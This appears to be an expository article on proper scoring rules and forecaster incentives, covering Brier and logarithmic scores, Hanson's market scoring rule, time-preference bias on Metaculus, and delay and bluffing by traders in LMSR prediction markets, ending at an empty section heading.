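# Eliciting honest forecasts from agents that can choose when to report or influence the outcome

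## Scoring rules, and what they assume about the forecaster

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the eventual outcome into a number, which can be a payment, a grade or a place in a ranking. Its purpose is to make forecasters honest. The principal, the person or institution that wants the forecast, cannot see what forecasters believe, and a badly chosen formula gives them a reason to report something else. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect to score at least as well by reporting their true beliefs as by reporting anything else. The rule is strictly proper if they expect every other report to score worse.

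Scoring rules grew out of weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wrote that the verification of forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, largely because people could not agree on a scale of goodness. He proposed what is now called the Brier score, and according to *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988), the National Weather Service used a slightly modified version of it for its rain forecasts. Weather suits the theory well because forecasters cannot influence whether it rains. A trader in a prediction market, however, can wait before trading or act on the event itself, and a published forecast of a bank run can help to start one.

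### Two scores and a worked example

A forecast of a yes-or-no event is a number r between 0 and 1. The quadratic or Brier loss is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not, so a smaller loss is better. Take a forecaster who believes that rain has probability 0.7. Reporting 0.7 brings a loss of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 brings 0.01 or 0.81, and the expected loss rises to 0.25. For any belief q the expected loss is

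q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

The term q(1 − q) reflects how uncertain the event is and does not depend on the report. The term (r − q)² is zero only at r = q, so the quadratic score is strictly proper.

Plausible formulas can fail this test. Suppose the principal pays r dollars if it rains and 1 − r dollars if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 expects 0.3 + 0.4r dollars, which is greatest at r = 1, so she does best by claiming to be certain of rain. A rule that pays one dollar whenever the outcome reported as more likely occurs is proper but not strictly proper, because every report above 0.5 earns her the same 0.7 dollars on average. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, also warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Meteorologists use skill scores to compare a forecaster's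 average score with that of a reference forecast, such as the local historical frequency. For the Brier skill score, the gain from misreporting one's belief fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.

The logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good introduced in 1952, is log r if the event happens and log(1 − r) if it does not. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that the literature treats scores sometimes as rewards and sometimes as losses. From here on, scores are rewards, so higher is better and the quadratic score is minus the quadratic loss. With natural logarithms, a forecaster whose belief is 0.7 expects a score of −0.611 from reporting 0.7 and −0.765 from reporting 0.9. The two scores differ most in how they treat extreme mistakes. A forecaster who gives probability zero to an event that then happens loses 1 under the quadratic score and an infinite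 amount under the logarithmic one. The negative of the logarithmic score is the cross-entropy loss on which developers train large language models, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023).

### The expected score of an honest forecaster

All proper scoring rules have one structure, which John McCarthy, better known as a computer scientist, described in 1956 and the statistician Leonard Savage developed in 1971. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief p. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, under mild regularity conditions, a rule for yes-or-no events is proper exactly when G is convex (its graph never bends downwards) and the two payments are

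S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) if the event happens,
S(p, 0) = G(p) − pG′(p) if it does not,

where G′(p) is the slope of G at p. Strict properness corresponds to strict convexity.

A forecaster with belief q who reports p expects a score of q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0), which simplifies to G(p) + G′(p)(q − p). This is the height, at q, of the tangent to G at p. A convex curve lies on or above all its tangents, so the forecaster does best by reporting q, which gives an expected score of G(q). A false report lowers the expected score by the gap at q between the curve and the tangent at p. For the quadratic score, G(p) = −p(1 − p). At a belief of 0.7, the tangent at 0.9 has height −0.25 and the curve has height −0.21, which are the two figures from the rain example with the sign reversed. (Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every number.) For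 the logarithmic score, G(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), the negative of Shannon's entropy.

| Honest belief | G, quadratic | G, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.325 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

G is higher at extreme beliefs, so an honest forecaster expects a better score on a near-certain event than on a coin toss. This does no harm if the forecaster can neither influence the event nor choose how much evidence to see before reporting. But suppose a forecaster's belief is 0.5, and tomorrow's satellite image will move it to either 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. Under the quadratic score, a forecaster who knows this expects −0.25 from reporting today and −0.09 from reporting tomorrow. A forecaster who could make the event certain would do better still. The principal can tilt G, for instance by adding a bonus paid only if it rains,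 but this adds a linear term and doesn't change the curvature. Strict properness requires that curvature, so every strictly proper rule gives the forecaster a reason to learn more before reporting.

McCarthy wanted that effect. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the 1956 paper began with a weatherman whose payment should induce him to state his actual probabilities, and went on to ask how the client could also get him to run the experiments that the client would choose to run at the same cost. The answer was to sell the weatherman the client's business and add a fair side bet on the weather. The convex curve is easy to find in this arrangement. Each action open to the business has an expected profit that is a straight line in the probability of rain, and the profit from the best action follows the upper edge of those lines, which is convex. (McCarthy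 also admitted that the mathematician Andrew Gleason had found an error in the paper, affecting the case of just two kinds of weather.)

The choice of rule determines how much accuracy is rewarded at each probability. At belief q, a small error e lowers the expected score by about ½G″(q)e², where G″ measures how sharply G curves. For the quadratic score, G″ is 2 everywhere, so an error of a given size lowers the expected score equally at any belief. For the logarithmic score, G″ is 1/(q(1 − q)), so the same small error lowers it about 25 times as much at a belief of 0.99 as at 0.5. A principal who cares about rare disasters has reason to prefer the logarithmic score, provided somebody can bear the losses.

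### From one forecaster to a market

A scoring rule elicits one person's belief, so a principal with ten experts gets ten numbers and still has to combine them. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), the economist Robin Hanson cites a result that makes averaging hard to justify. It concerns two reasonable demands on a pooled forecast. If all the experts consider two events independent, the pooled forecast should too, and it should be the same whether the experts learn new facts before or after the pooling. Only a pooled forecast that copies a single expert meets both demands. Betting markets do produce one number, but they need several people willing to bet on the same question at the same time. Fully rational traders should also refuse to bet against one another, since an offer to bet is a sign that the other side knows something.

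Hanson's answer was the market scoring rule, a scoring rule that people share in sequence. The market always displays a current forecast. Anyone may replace it with a new one, and when the outcome i is known receives

S(new forecast, i) − S(old forecast, i).

The trader cannot change the old forecast, so subtracting its score does not affect the choice of the new one, and honesty is optimal whenever it would be under the plain scoring rule. Each trader in effect pays off the previous one. When the payments are summed over all trades, the intermediate scores cancel, so the patron who funds the market owes only the last forecast's score minus the first's, however many people traded.

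With the logarithmic score, S = b log(probability given to the outcome that occurred), the result is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR. The constant b sets the scale. If the market opens with equal probabilities on n outcomes, the patron loses most when the final forecast puts probability 1 on what then happens, and that loss is b log n, or about 0.69b for a yes-or-no question. On the traders' side, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, give the expected profit from moving the forecast from r to one's true belief p as b times the relative entropy of p with respect to r:

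b · Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / rᵢ).

Relative entropy measures how far one distribution lies from another, and it is zero only when they coincide.

If a market stands at 0.5 and a trader correctly believes the probability is 0.7, moving the forecast to 0.7 wins the trader b log(0.7/0.5) = 0.336b if the event happens and loses b log(0.5/0.3) = 0.511b if it does not. The expected gain is 0.082b. With b at 100 dollars, the trader risks about 51 dollars for an expected gain of about 8. Moving the forecast to 0.9 instead would give the trader an expected loss of 0.071b. If a better-informed trader later moves the forecast from 0.7 to 0.9 and the event happens, the second trader collects 0.251b. The patron then pays the two traders 0.588b in total, the same as for a single move from 0.5 to 0.9.

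Users of such a market usually see shares and prices. The market maker sells a share that pays one dollar if the event happens. The share's price is the current forecast, and it rises as people buy. Moving the price from 0.5 to 0.7 takes about 0.85b shares at a total cost of 0.51b dollars. A larger b makes the price harder to move, increases the patron's possible loss, and pays traders more for what they know. The LessWrong post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* describes b in terms of this payment for information.

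In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) gives a further reason to prefer the logarithmic version. A bet on rain on Tuesday given rain on Monday does not change the market's probability of rain on Monday, and with three or more outcomes no other market scoring rule guarantees this. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020), a report on a 2015 workshop, lists among the design's users the companies Consensus Point, Inkling and Augur and the academic forecasting projects SciCast and the Good Judgment Project.

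### What the honesty result needs

The proof compares q·S(r, 1) + (1 − q)·S(r, 0) across different reports r. It holds if the forecaster cares only about this expression and q does not change as r varies. These assumptions amount to six conditions, each of which fails in some practical cases.

| Condition | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| No influence on the event | Traders who change the outcome or tamper with its measurement; a published bank-run forecast; forecasts that decide which action the principal takes; AI predictors whose output steers events |
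| One report, at a time the forecaster does not choose | Traders who delay or bluff in a prediction market, and the payment schemes meant to make them prompt |
| Payment at a fixed time | Questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that can resolve early |
| One question | Traders active in several linked markets |
| No stake outside the score | Traders with money on the outcome; contests with a single prize |
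| An outcome that somebody eventually observes | An AI model's knowledge of things its user cannot check |

McCarthy's 1956 paper explicitly rules out influence. Its fourth assumption, quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, is that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". The assumption needs to include the principal because a government that reads a forecast of rising Covid infections and orders social distancing has changed q, even though the forecaster only reported. When a forecast affects q, honesty needs a new definition. Oesterheld and colleagues use the fixed point, a forecast that is still accurate once its own effect has been counted. The shape of G suggests that a forecaster with influence will lean towards whatever makes the event easier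 to predict.

Hanson acknowledged in a note to the 2003 paper that its analysis is limited to one report per trader. It ignores the possibility that a trader's report sways later traders and so changes what that trader can earn by reporting again. Hanson argued that if trading ever settles down, so that nobody expects further changes, the final forecast should be the one each person would give to a simple scoring rule. The argument does not show whether trading does settle, or how long it takes. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues study traders who return, some of whom profit by bluffing, which means trading against their own information to mislead the others.

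A delay in payment is harmless if it is the same for every outcome. Hanson suggests that traders could post their deposits in shares of an index fund, so the money earns a return while they wait. This does not help when the payment date depends on the outcome. A question on whether something will happen before 2030 can pay out early on "yes" but only in 2030 on "no". An impatient forecaster then gives the earlier payment more weight than its probability justifies.

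A sum of proper scores is also proper, so having many questions is not a problem in itself, but it becomes one when a trader's report on one question moves the price of another in which the same trader can profit.

Hanson's 2007 paper assumes that the forecaster is risk-neutral and values a dollar equally whether or not the event occurs. In theory, the principal can correct for risk aversion by paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, so that the score determines the chance of winning rather than the size of the payment. Competition is harder to correct for. Suppose two forecasters both believe the probability is 0.7, and only the better score wins a prize. If both report 0.7, they tie, but if one reports 0.71 instead, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, which both believe is 70 percent likely. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* cites two theoretical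 studies that also conclude that competing to be the most accurate distorts forecasts. It cites a third in which the principal benefits from the distortion, because competitors give more weight to their private information and this improves their combined forecast.

A forecast can't be scored until its outcome is observed. Hanson assumes that people can someday verify the answer "with little controversy". Language models trained on forecasting scores usually meet that condition, because their developers can pick questions with known answers. It is less certain that these models maximise their expected score, which the theorem also assumes. The theorem identifies the report with the highest expected score, but training may not produce a model that gives that report.

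## Metaculus questions that can resolve early

On the website Metaculus, members of the public forecast world events for points, rankings and sometimes prize money. Many questions ask whether something will happen before a deadline, so points can arrive early only if the answer is "yes". A forecaster who prefers early rewards then does best by reporting a higher probability than she believes, even under a strictly proper score. Hoga and Lehmann (2026) prove this in *Time preference effects in forecasting* and look for the distortion in Metaculus forecasts made between 2015 and 2024.

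### Why early payment raises the report

Their example is a best-of-three series in which Alice has won the first match against Bob. Alice can win the series in match two or three, but Bob can win it only in match three. A forecaster reports a probability G that Alice wins the series. As soon as the series ends, the forecaster receives a fixed reward minus her Brier loss. She values a payoff 1 + r times as much after match two as after match three.

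Let E[X] be her true belief that Alice wins the series, and P(early) her belief that Alice wins it in match two. She then minimises

(E[X] + P(early)r)(1 − G)² + (1 − E[X])G².

Without discounting, the first bracket would be just E[X]. The extra term is there because an early win counts for more. Setting the derivative to zero gives her best report:

G = (E[X] + P(early)r) / (1 + P(early)r).

If the players are evenly matched, P(early) is 0.5 and E[X] is 0.75. The best report is 0.762 when r is 0.1 and 0.8 when r is 0.5. In the second case, the honest odds of 3 to 1 become 4 to 1 because the forecaster gives a win for Alice, averaged over the two possible dates, one third more weight than a win for Bob. Another strictly proper score would not help, because giving an outcome extra weight affects the forecaster's calculation in the same way as believing it more likely, so every such score leads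 to the same report.

If the question had been whether Bob will win, the forecaster would score best by reporting too low a probability, since only a "no" can come early. Some questions can resolve early either way. For example, before the last game, Liverpool could have secured the 2021–22 Premier League or lost any chance of winning it. Whether the best report is too high or too low then depends on when the forecaster expects each answer.

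Forecasts of when something will happen have the same problem. Such a forecast is a curve F(t), the probability that the event has happened by time t. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up the Brier loss of the curve at every moment until the question's deadline. Let T be the date of the event, or the deadline if nothing has happened by then. Hoga and Lehmann prove that a forecaster who discounts a payment at time T by the factor e^(−rT) does best to report

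G(t) = F(t) · E[e^(−rT) | T ≤ t] / E[e^(−rT)].

The fraction is the average discount factor for dates up to t divided by the average for all dates. It is never below 1, so the reported curve never lies below the true one. Suppose an event is certain to happen within a year and equally likely at any moment. A forecaster with r = 1 reports a 62 percent chance that it happens in the first six months, and one with r = 0.1 reports 51 percent. As r grows without limit, the reported probability concentrates on the earliest possible date. If the event might not happen by the deadline, the forecaster also overstates the chance that it happens at all.

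### What the Metaculus forecasts show

If forecasters respond to this incentive, their forecasts should be too high on questions that can resolve early only as "yes", but not on questions with a fixed date. Hoga and Lehmann sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions by hand. Of these, 775 had fixed dates, such as whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 could resolve early only as "yes", such as whether Emmanuel Macron would dissolve the National Assembly before the end of his term. 197 could resolve early only as "no", and 235 were ambiguous. They left out questions whose deadlines had not passed by August 2024, because those that had already resolved would include too many events that happened surprisingly soon.

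Nobody can observe a forecaster's beliefs, so the test relies on calibration, meaning whether events given a 25 percent probability happen 25 percent of the time. Events given 25 percent happened 23.2 percent of the time on fixed-date questions and 17.1 percent of the time on questions whose events could only occur early.

The two groups also differ in topic and perhaps in who makes the forecasts. Elections account for a quarter of the fixed-date forecasts and 3 percent of the others. Hoga and Lehmann therefore used 80 topic labels to weight the forecasts so that both groups had a similar mix of topics. They also compared each forecaster's calibration on the two kinds of question, fitting a line for each kind, and averaged the differences across 202 active forecasters. The table gives the forecasts that the averaged lines imply.

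| How often the events happened | Forecast, fixed date | Forecast, could only occur early |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.1% | 15.1% |
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 57.7% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% |
| 90% | 89.1% | 100.4% |

The impossible figure in the last row comes from fitting a straight line to data that flatten near the top. In the other rows the gap is sizeable, and the topic weights barely change it. Hoga and Lehmann estimate that closing it would improve the accuracy of the early-resolving forecasts by at least 3.5 percent. The statistical uncertainty is probably larger than they report, because the 202 forecasters answered many of the same questions, so one surprising turn in the war in Ukraine could shift many of their calibration lines together.

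Hoga and Lehmann also repeated the analysis using only each person's first forecast on a question, and then using only the last. At a frequency of 50 percent, their coefficients imply a gap of about 5.7 points for first forecasts and 3.4 for last ones. Impatience would produce this pattern, because forecasters usually wait longer to be rewarded for a first forecast than for a last one. The pattern would also appear if forecasters started with any mistaken belief and corrected it as news arrived.

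### Impatience or a mistaken belief

A listener at one of Hoga and Lehmann's talks suggested an alternative explanation, that people may simply overestimate the chance of wars, resignations and breakthroughs without considering when they will receive their points. Hoga and Lehmann reply that if impatience is the cause, reversing a question should reverse the distortion, and that a cognitive bias is unlikely to be so sensitive to wording. They cite the 197 questions that could resolve early only as "no", such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup. Forecasts on these were too low on average, as the theory predicts, but the pattern is less clear. Most of these questions concern sports competitions, and there are too few for the full analysis.

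The reply counts against a habit of leaning towards "yes" as the explanation, but not against a mistaken belief about the world. Someone who overestimates the chance of a coup will give too high a number for "will there be a coup?" and too low a number for "will the government survive?", as an impatient forecaster would. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to keep the question the same and change only the payment date. Hoga and Lehmann also call for a controlled experiment.

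The size of the gap is another reason for caution. Going from 32.9 to 36.4 percent raises the odds by about 17 percent. On a forecast looking 227 days ahead, the average in the data, a forecaster who discounts at 10 percent a year would raise the odds by at most 6 percent, even if she expected any "yes" to come immediately. Either people discount points on a website much more steeply than money, or something besides impatience contributes to the gap. Hoga and Lehmann think these forecasters distorted their reports far less than they would have if they had fully followed the incentive, because people like to be honest and some do not know how the scoring works.

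Steep discounting does occur. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) quotes a forecaster in the top 1 percent on CSET-Foretell about whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. He wrote that a "yes" would bring him many points, but a "no" was years away, and "likely, I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". His discount rate, r, was close to infinite. The Metaculus study shows convincingly that forecasts on questions that can resolve early run high, but it is weaker evidence that impatience accounts for the whole excess.

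### Four repairs and their costs

Hoga and Lehmann discuss four repairs. One is to make later rewards larger, multiplying a reward at time t by e^(rt) to cancel the discounting. This requires knowing each forecaster's discount rate r, which nobody observes, and it makes the points harder to understand. Another is to leave the incentive alone and correct the forecasts afterwards. In the best-of-three example, the true belief is G − P(early)r(1 − G). This correction also requires knowing r, as well as the forecaster's beliefs about timing, and Hoga and Lehmann warn against assuming that the effect is the same size in other settings as on Metaculus.

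Abolishing rewards would remove both the incentive to exaggerate and the reward for accuracy. It would also be hard to do, because a commentator who predicts a crash gains a reputation as soon as it happens, even if nobody formally scores forecasts.

The paper favors asking about a fixed date and paying everyone on that date. The waiting time is then the same for both answers, so discounting no longer affects the best report. However, the principal has to choose the date. Forecasters may not care at all about a reward that is far off, but a question about a close date tells the principal nothing about the long term. Hoga and Lehmann add that a few dated questions give less detail than a full curve.

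That last drawback is avoidable. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows how to score a whole curve properly when observations stop at a fixed horizon, as they do for a seven-day flood forecast. A principal can score the curve up to the horizon and hold every payment until then. Taggart and colleagues also prove that no score based on such cut-off observations makes it optimal to report an average honestly, so she cannot elicit the expected date this way, though she can still elicit medians and other quantiles.

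Asking about several deadlines does not remove the incentive to favour "yes" if each question still pays early. The prediction market Polymarket lists many events with several deadlines. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) reports that a week before the US strike on Iran of 28 February 2026, the contract for a strike by 28 February traded at 0.20, the one for 31 March at 0.63 and the one for 31 December at 0.75. Together these prices give a rough forecast of the date. But a "yes" on any of the contracts pays soon after the event, while a "no" pays only after the deadline, so an impatient trader still has a reason to favour "yes".

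### Averaging a score over the life of a question

People revise their forecasts while a question is open, so a platform also has to decide which forecasts to count. Metaculus counts all of them. In an example from its *Scores FAQ*, a question stays open for five days and resolves "yes". A forecaster joins on day two with 40 percent, then moves to 70 percent on day three and 80 percent on day five. The site's Baseline score is a logarithmic score rescaled so that a forecast of 50 percent earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. Her daily scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, and she receives their average, 27.

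If a question resolves before its scheduled end, Metaculus enters a score of zero for every remaining day and still divides by the full length. Users who were right early often wonder why they earned so little. Sempere and Lawsen show what happens without the zeros. In 2021, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, two sites that ran on software from the company Cultivate Labs, averaged only over the days before a question resolved. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance of happening at the end of the first two weeks, and that otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves "no". A forecaster reports p for two weeks and zero after that. If the event happens, those two weeks are her entire record. If it does not, they are 2/52 of it. Her expected Brier loss is

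0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 · (2/52) · p²,

which is smallest at p = 0.74. Someone who believes 10 percent should report 74 percent, however patient she is. If the site gives the two weeks a weight of 2/52 in both cases, the best report is 10 percent again. In effect each day becomes a separate question, with a weight that the outcome cannot change.

Good Judgment, the company behind Good Judgment Open, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the flaw. It had raised the problem during the forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, but other participants voted against fixing it. The company's professional forecasters use a platform with a proper scoring rule. CSET-Foretell changed hands twice and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has since closed.

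According to Sempere and Lawsen, Metaculus already scored early resolutions correctly in 2021, so this flaw is unlikely to explain what Hoga and Lehmann found there. The zeros give each day the same weight whatever the outcome, but they don't solve the problem of impatience, because the forecaster still receives the points for a "yes" sooner than the points for a "no".

Time-averaging reduces how much a forecaster can gain by joining late. Besides the Baseline score, Metaculus calculates a Peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everybody else's. A forecaster who joins halfway and then outperforms the others by 20 points receives only 10. Anyone who expects to beat the others therefore has an incentive to start at once, while anyone who expects to do worse has an incentive to stay out. Both halves of a question's duration count equally,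 although the outcome is usually harder to forecast in the first half. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* argues that a forecast of next year's industry sales with a 1 percent error is better when made 365 days before the figure is published than when made five days before. The Peer score only partly accounts for this difference in difficulty, by comparing forecasters who face the same difficulty on the same day.

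Forecasters who stop updating score badly because their last number stands until they change it. On a question with a deadline, even a good forecast becomes outdated without any news, since the event has less time left to happen. In an essay on its scoring system, Metaculus concedes that a poor score may reflect a forecaster's lack of time rather than poor judgement. It accepts this because its users want forecasts that stay current. Under the 2024 rules in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions*, forecasters could avoid this problem by quitting a question, after which they received no scores for the days that followed.

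### Scoring at one moment, and hiding information

The alternative is a spot score, which counts only the forecast standing at one chosen moment, by default when Metaculus first reveals the Community Prediction, its combined forecast. This lets a forecaster who can spare one afternoon compete on equal terms with one who checks the news every day. But forecasters have no reason to report before that moment or update after it, and anyone who arrives later earns nothing. Metaculus considers spot scores suitable for short contests in which everyone forecasts at once. It has also suggested a ranking based on forecasts one tenth of the way through a question's life. A spot score removes the bias towards early outcomes only if the site also fixes the date on which it awards the points.

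Both methods can reward secrecy if the score compares forecasters with one another. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so a forecaster who explains a good argument in the comments helps her rivals and lowers her own score. Sempere and Lawsen found that the ten leading Metaculus forecasters commented on between 0.7 and 60 percent of the questions they forecast, and six of the ten commented on 12 percent or fewer. These figures alone don't show that competition discouraged comments, since writing them also takes time. But one top-ten forecaster reported commenting less, especially in tournaments with prize money, after realising that it was better not to share.

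A forecast can give information away even without a comment, because it moves the Community Prediction, which others can copy. The combined forecast is more accurate than most individual forecasts, so somebody who knows nothing about a question can earn a positive Peer score by repeating it. Metaculus therefore hides the Community Prediction at the start of many tournament questions, usually for two or three days. If a spot score is taken when this period ends, forecasters have little reason to withhold a forecast, since rivals cannot see its effect in time to use it. Under a time-averaged score, a forecaster must weigh the points she earns by forecasting now against the lead she loses once others have seen her forecast's effect. Traders in a prediction market face a similar choice about when to reveal what they know.

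## Delay and bluffing by two traders in a prediction market

A trader who can return to a market may earn more by waiting, or by bluffing and correcting the forecast later. This can happen with only two traders and three turns, where Alice may trade first, then Bob, then Alice again before the market closes. Chen and colleagues studied this game under the LMSR, and much of the later work on the timing of trades builds on it.

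Before the first turn, each trader receives a signal, which is private information about the event. Both traders want only to maximise their expected profit and know how the two signals relate to each other and to the event. The market opens at the probability that someone with neither signal would give the event. The parameter b is 1, so profits are in units of b, and logarithms are natural.

Bob trades only once, so he does best to report what he believes, given his signal and whatever he infers from Alice's trade. Alice also does best to report what she believes in her second trade, because it is her last. By then she can usually work out Bob's signal from his trade, so the closing forecast is the one they would have reached by pooling their knowledge. Because the intermediate scores cancel, their combined expected profit is then the same however Alice begins. Her first trade affects only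 how they divide that profit, so any change in it that raises her expected share lowers Bob's by the same amount.

### Two examples with opposite answers

Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private. The event happens only if both coins land heads, so the market opens at 0.25. An honest first trader with heads moves the forecast to 0.5 and expects a profit of 0.5 log 2 + 0.5 log(0.5/0.75) = 0.144. With tails, she moves it to 0 and earns log(1/0.75) = 0.288 for certain. Her average profit is 0.216.

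The second trader does better, earning 0.347 on average. If the first trader had a 0, the forecast is already correct and the second trader earns nothing. If the first had a 1, the forecast stands at 0.5 and the second trader knows the outcome, so moving the forecast to 0 or 1 earns log 2 = 0.693. Alice therefore prefers to let Bob go first. If she leaves the forecast at 0.25 and Bob infers nothing from that, he makes the first honest trade and expects 0.216, while she expects 0.347 on her last turn.

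Suppose the event has a prior probability of 0.5, and each trader has a signal that is right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. A first trader with a "yes" signal moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 and expects to gain 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4 = 0.193. The second trader's signal matches the first 68 percent of the time. If the signals match, the second trader moves the forecast to 0.941 and expects to gain 0.081. If they differ, the second trader moves it back to 0.5 and expects to gain 0.223. The average gain from trading second is 0.126, which is less than the 0.193 from trading first, so in this example Alice should trade at once.

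In the coin example, the two traders would expect to earn a total of 0.432 if each could trade first, less than the 0.562 they earn by combining what they know. Chen and colleagues call such signals complements. In the 80 percent example, the total from trading first is 0.385, more than the 0.319 from combining what they know, and the signals are substitutes because each makes the other less valuable.

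Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, explain the difference with mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They show that a trader's expected profit from revealing a signal under the LMSR equals the mutual information between the signal and the event, given what the market already knows. It follows that the advantage of trading first rather than second is

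I(A; B) − I(A; B | E),

where A and B are the two signals and E is the event. The first term measures how much the signals tell about each other beforehand, and the second how much they tell about each other once the outcome is known. In the 80 percent example these are 0.066 and 0. Each signal partly repeats the other, and whoever trades first is paid for the part they share. In the coin example they are 0 and 0.131. One coin says nothing about the other until somebody learns that the event did not happen, after which a 1 in Alice's hand means that Bob has a 0.

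### When honesty is an equilibrium

In an equilibrium, no trader could gain by changing only their own strategy, and traders draw correct inferences from one another's strategies. Chen and colleagues ask whether reporting honestly and immediately is an equilibrium under two assumptions about the signals.

Signals are conditionally independent if, once the outcome is known, one signal gives no further information about the other. This is true in the 80 percent example. It is also true when buyers try to judge whether a factory used good materials and each knows only whether their own purchase broke in its first month, because breakages are independent once the quality of the materials is known. Chen and colleagues prove that when signals are conditionally independent, honest trading at the first opportunity is the only equilibrium for any finite number of traders and turns. If the number of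 turns is unlimited, it is the only equilibrium that finishes after finitely many trades.

Signals are unconditionally independent if one reveals nothing about the other before the outcome is known, as with the coins. Chen and colleagues give the example of an election in which each voter knows only their own vote. With such signals, immediate honesty is not an equilibrium if anyone trades more than once. This theorem requires each signal to make a difference whatever the others are. The coin example doesn't meet this condition, because Bob's coin is irrelevant if Alice has a 0, but the profits calculated above show that immediate honesty is not an equilibrium there either.

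*The Structure of Signals* (Wellman, Hong and Page, 2012) connects the two assumptions to cause and effect. Signals are substitutes when they are independent effects of a common cause, as breakages are effects of the thing the market is forecasting. They are complements when they are independent causes of a common effect, as votes are causes of the election result. As a rough guide, traders have reason to hurry if each has seen a different effect of the same fact, and reason to wait if each knows one of the causes of the result.

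With unlimited turns and unconditionally independent signals, Chen and colleagues prove that no equilibrium reveals all the information after a finite number of trades. Suppose one did, and Alice and Bob were the last two traders to reveal anything. Alice would then face the three-turn game, where she could mislead Bob, let him trade, and then correct the forecast. So she would not be honest on her supposed last informative trade, which contradicts the assumption. The forecast could still get ever closer to the right value. Gao, Zhang and Chen, in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, cite work by the economist Michael Ostrovsky that gives conditions under which it does so in every equilibrium.

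### What a bluff costs and what it earns

Suppose Bob expects Alice to trade honestly. She has signal a but trades as if she had signal a′, and after Bob's trade she corrects the forecast. Chen and colleagues calculate how much more she expects to earn than by being honest:

Σ Pr(s | a) · D(p(a, s) ‖ p(a′, s)) − D(p(a) ‖ p(a′)).

The sum runs over Bob's possible signals s, p is the probability of the event given the signals in brackets, and D is relative entropy, which also gives a trader's expected profit. The sum is what she earns by correcting the forecast after Bob has relied on her lie in making his own. The last term is what she loses by moving the forecast from her true belief to the false one.

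In the 80 percent example, suppose Alice's signal is "yes" but she moves the forecast from 0.5 down to 0.2. She expects to lose 0.639 on that trade. Bob's signal is probably "yes" too, in which case he moves the forecast back up to 0.5 and gains part of what she lost. Her second trade earns 0.560 on average, so she loses 0.079 overall, whereas honesty would have earned her 0.193. When signals are conditionally independent, this kind of bluff always does worse than honesty, because Bob's signal tends to contradict it.

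If the signals are independent, Bob's signal is no more likely to contradict a lie than to support it. Because relative entropy is convex, the sum is then at least as large as the cost, and strictly larger when every signal always matters. In the coin example, if Alice has a 0 and moves the forecast to 0.5, a trusting Bob with a 1 moves it to 1. Alice then moves it to 0. Her profit is unlimited in theory, but in practice it could not exceed what Bob was able to stake.

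A sensible Bob would not be so trusting. To find out how much he should trust Alice, Chen and colleagues study a restricted version in which she cannot wait and must trade either honestly or as if she had a 1. With fair coins, there is an equilibrium in which, when Alice has a 0, she pretends to have a 1 a third of the time. When Bob has a 1 and sees the forecast at 0.5, he believes there is a 0.75 probability that Alice also has a 1, so he moves the forecast to 0.75 instead of 1.

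If Alice has a 0 and bluffs by moving the forecast to 0.5, she loses log(0.75/0.5) = 0.405. Half the time Bob also has a 0 and moves the forecast to 0 himself. The other half he moves it to 0.75, and she earns log(1/0.25) = 1.386 by moving it to 0. On average she makes −0.405 + 0.693 = 0.288, the same as she would have earned by moving the forecast to 0 at the start.

With a 0, she gains nothing from the bluff itself. She gains when she has a 1, because Bob no longer fully believes her. He stops at 0.75, so she can profit further by moving the forecast to 1, which raises her expected profit from 0.144 to 0.288. Averaged over both coins, she earns 0.288, compared with 0.216 if she were always honest and Bob knew it. Poker players bluff for a similar reason, since opponents who never suspect a bluff learn to fold against strong hands.

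### Why waiting beats bluffing

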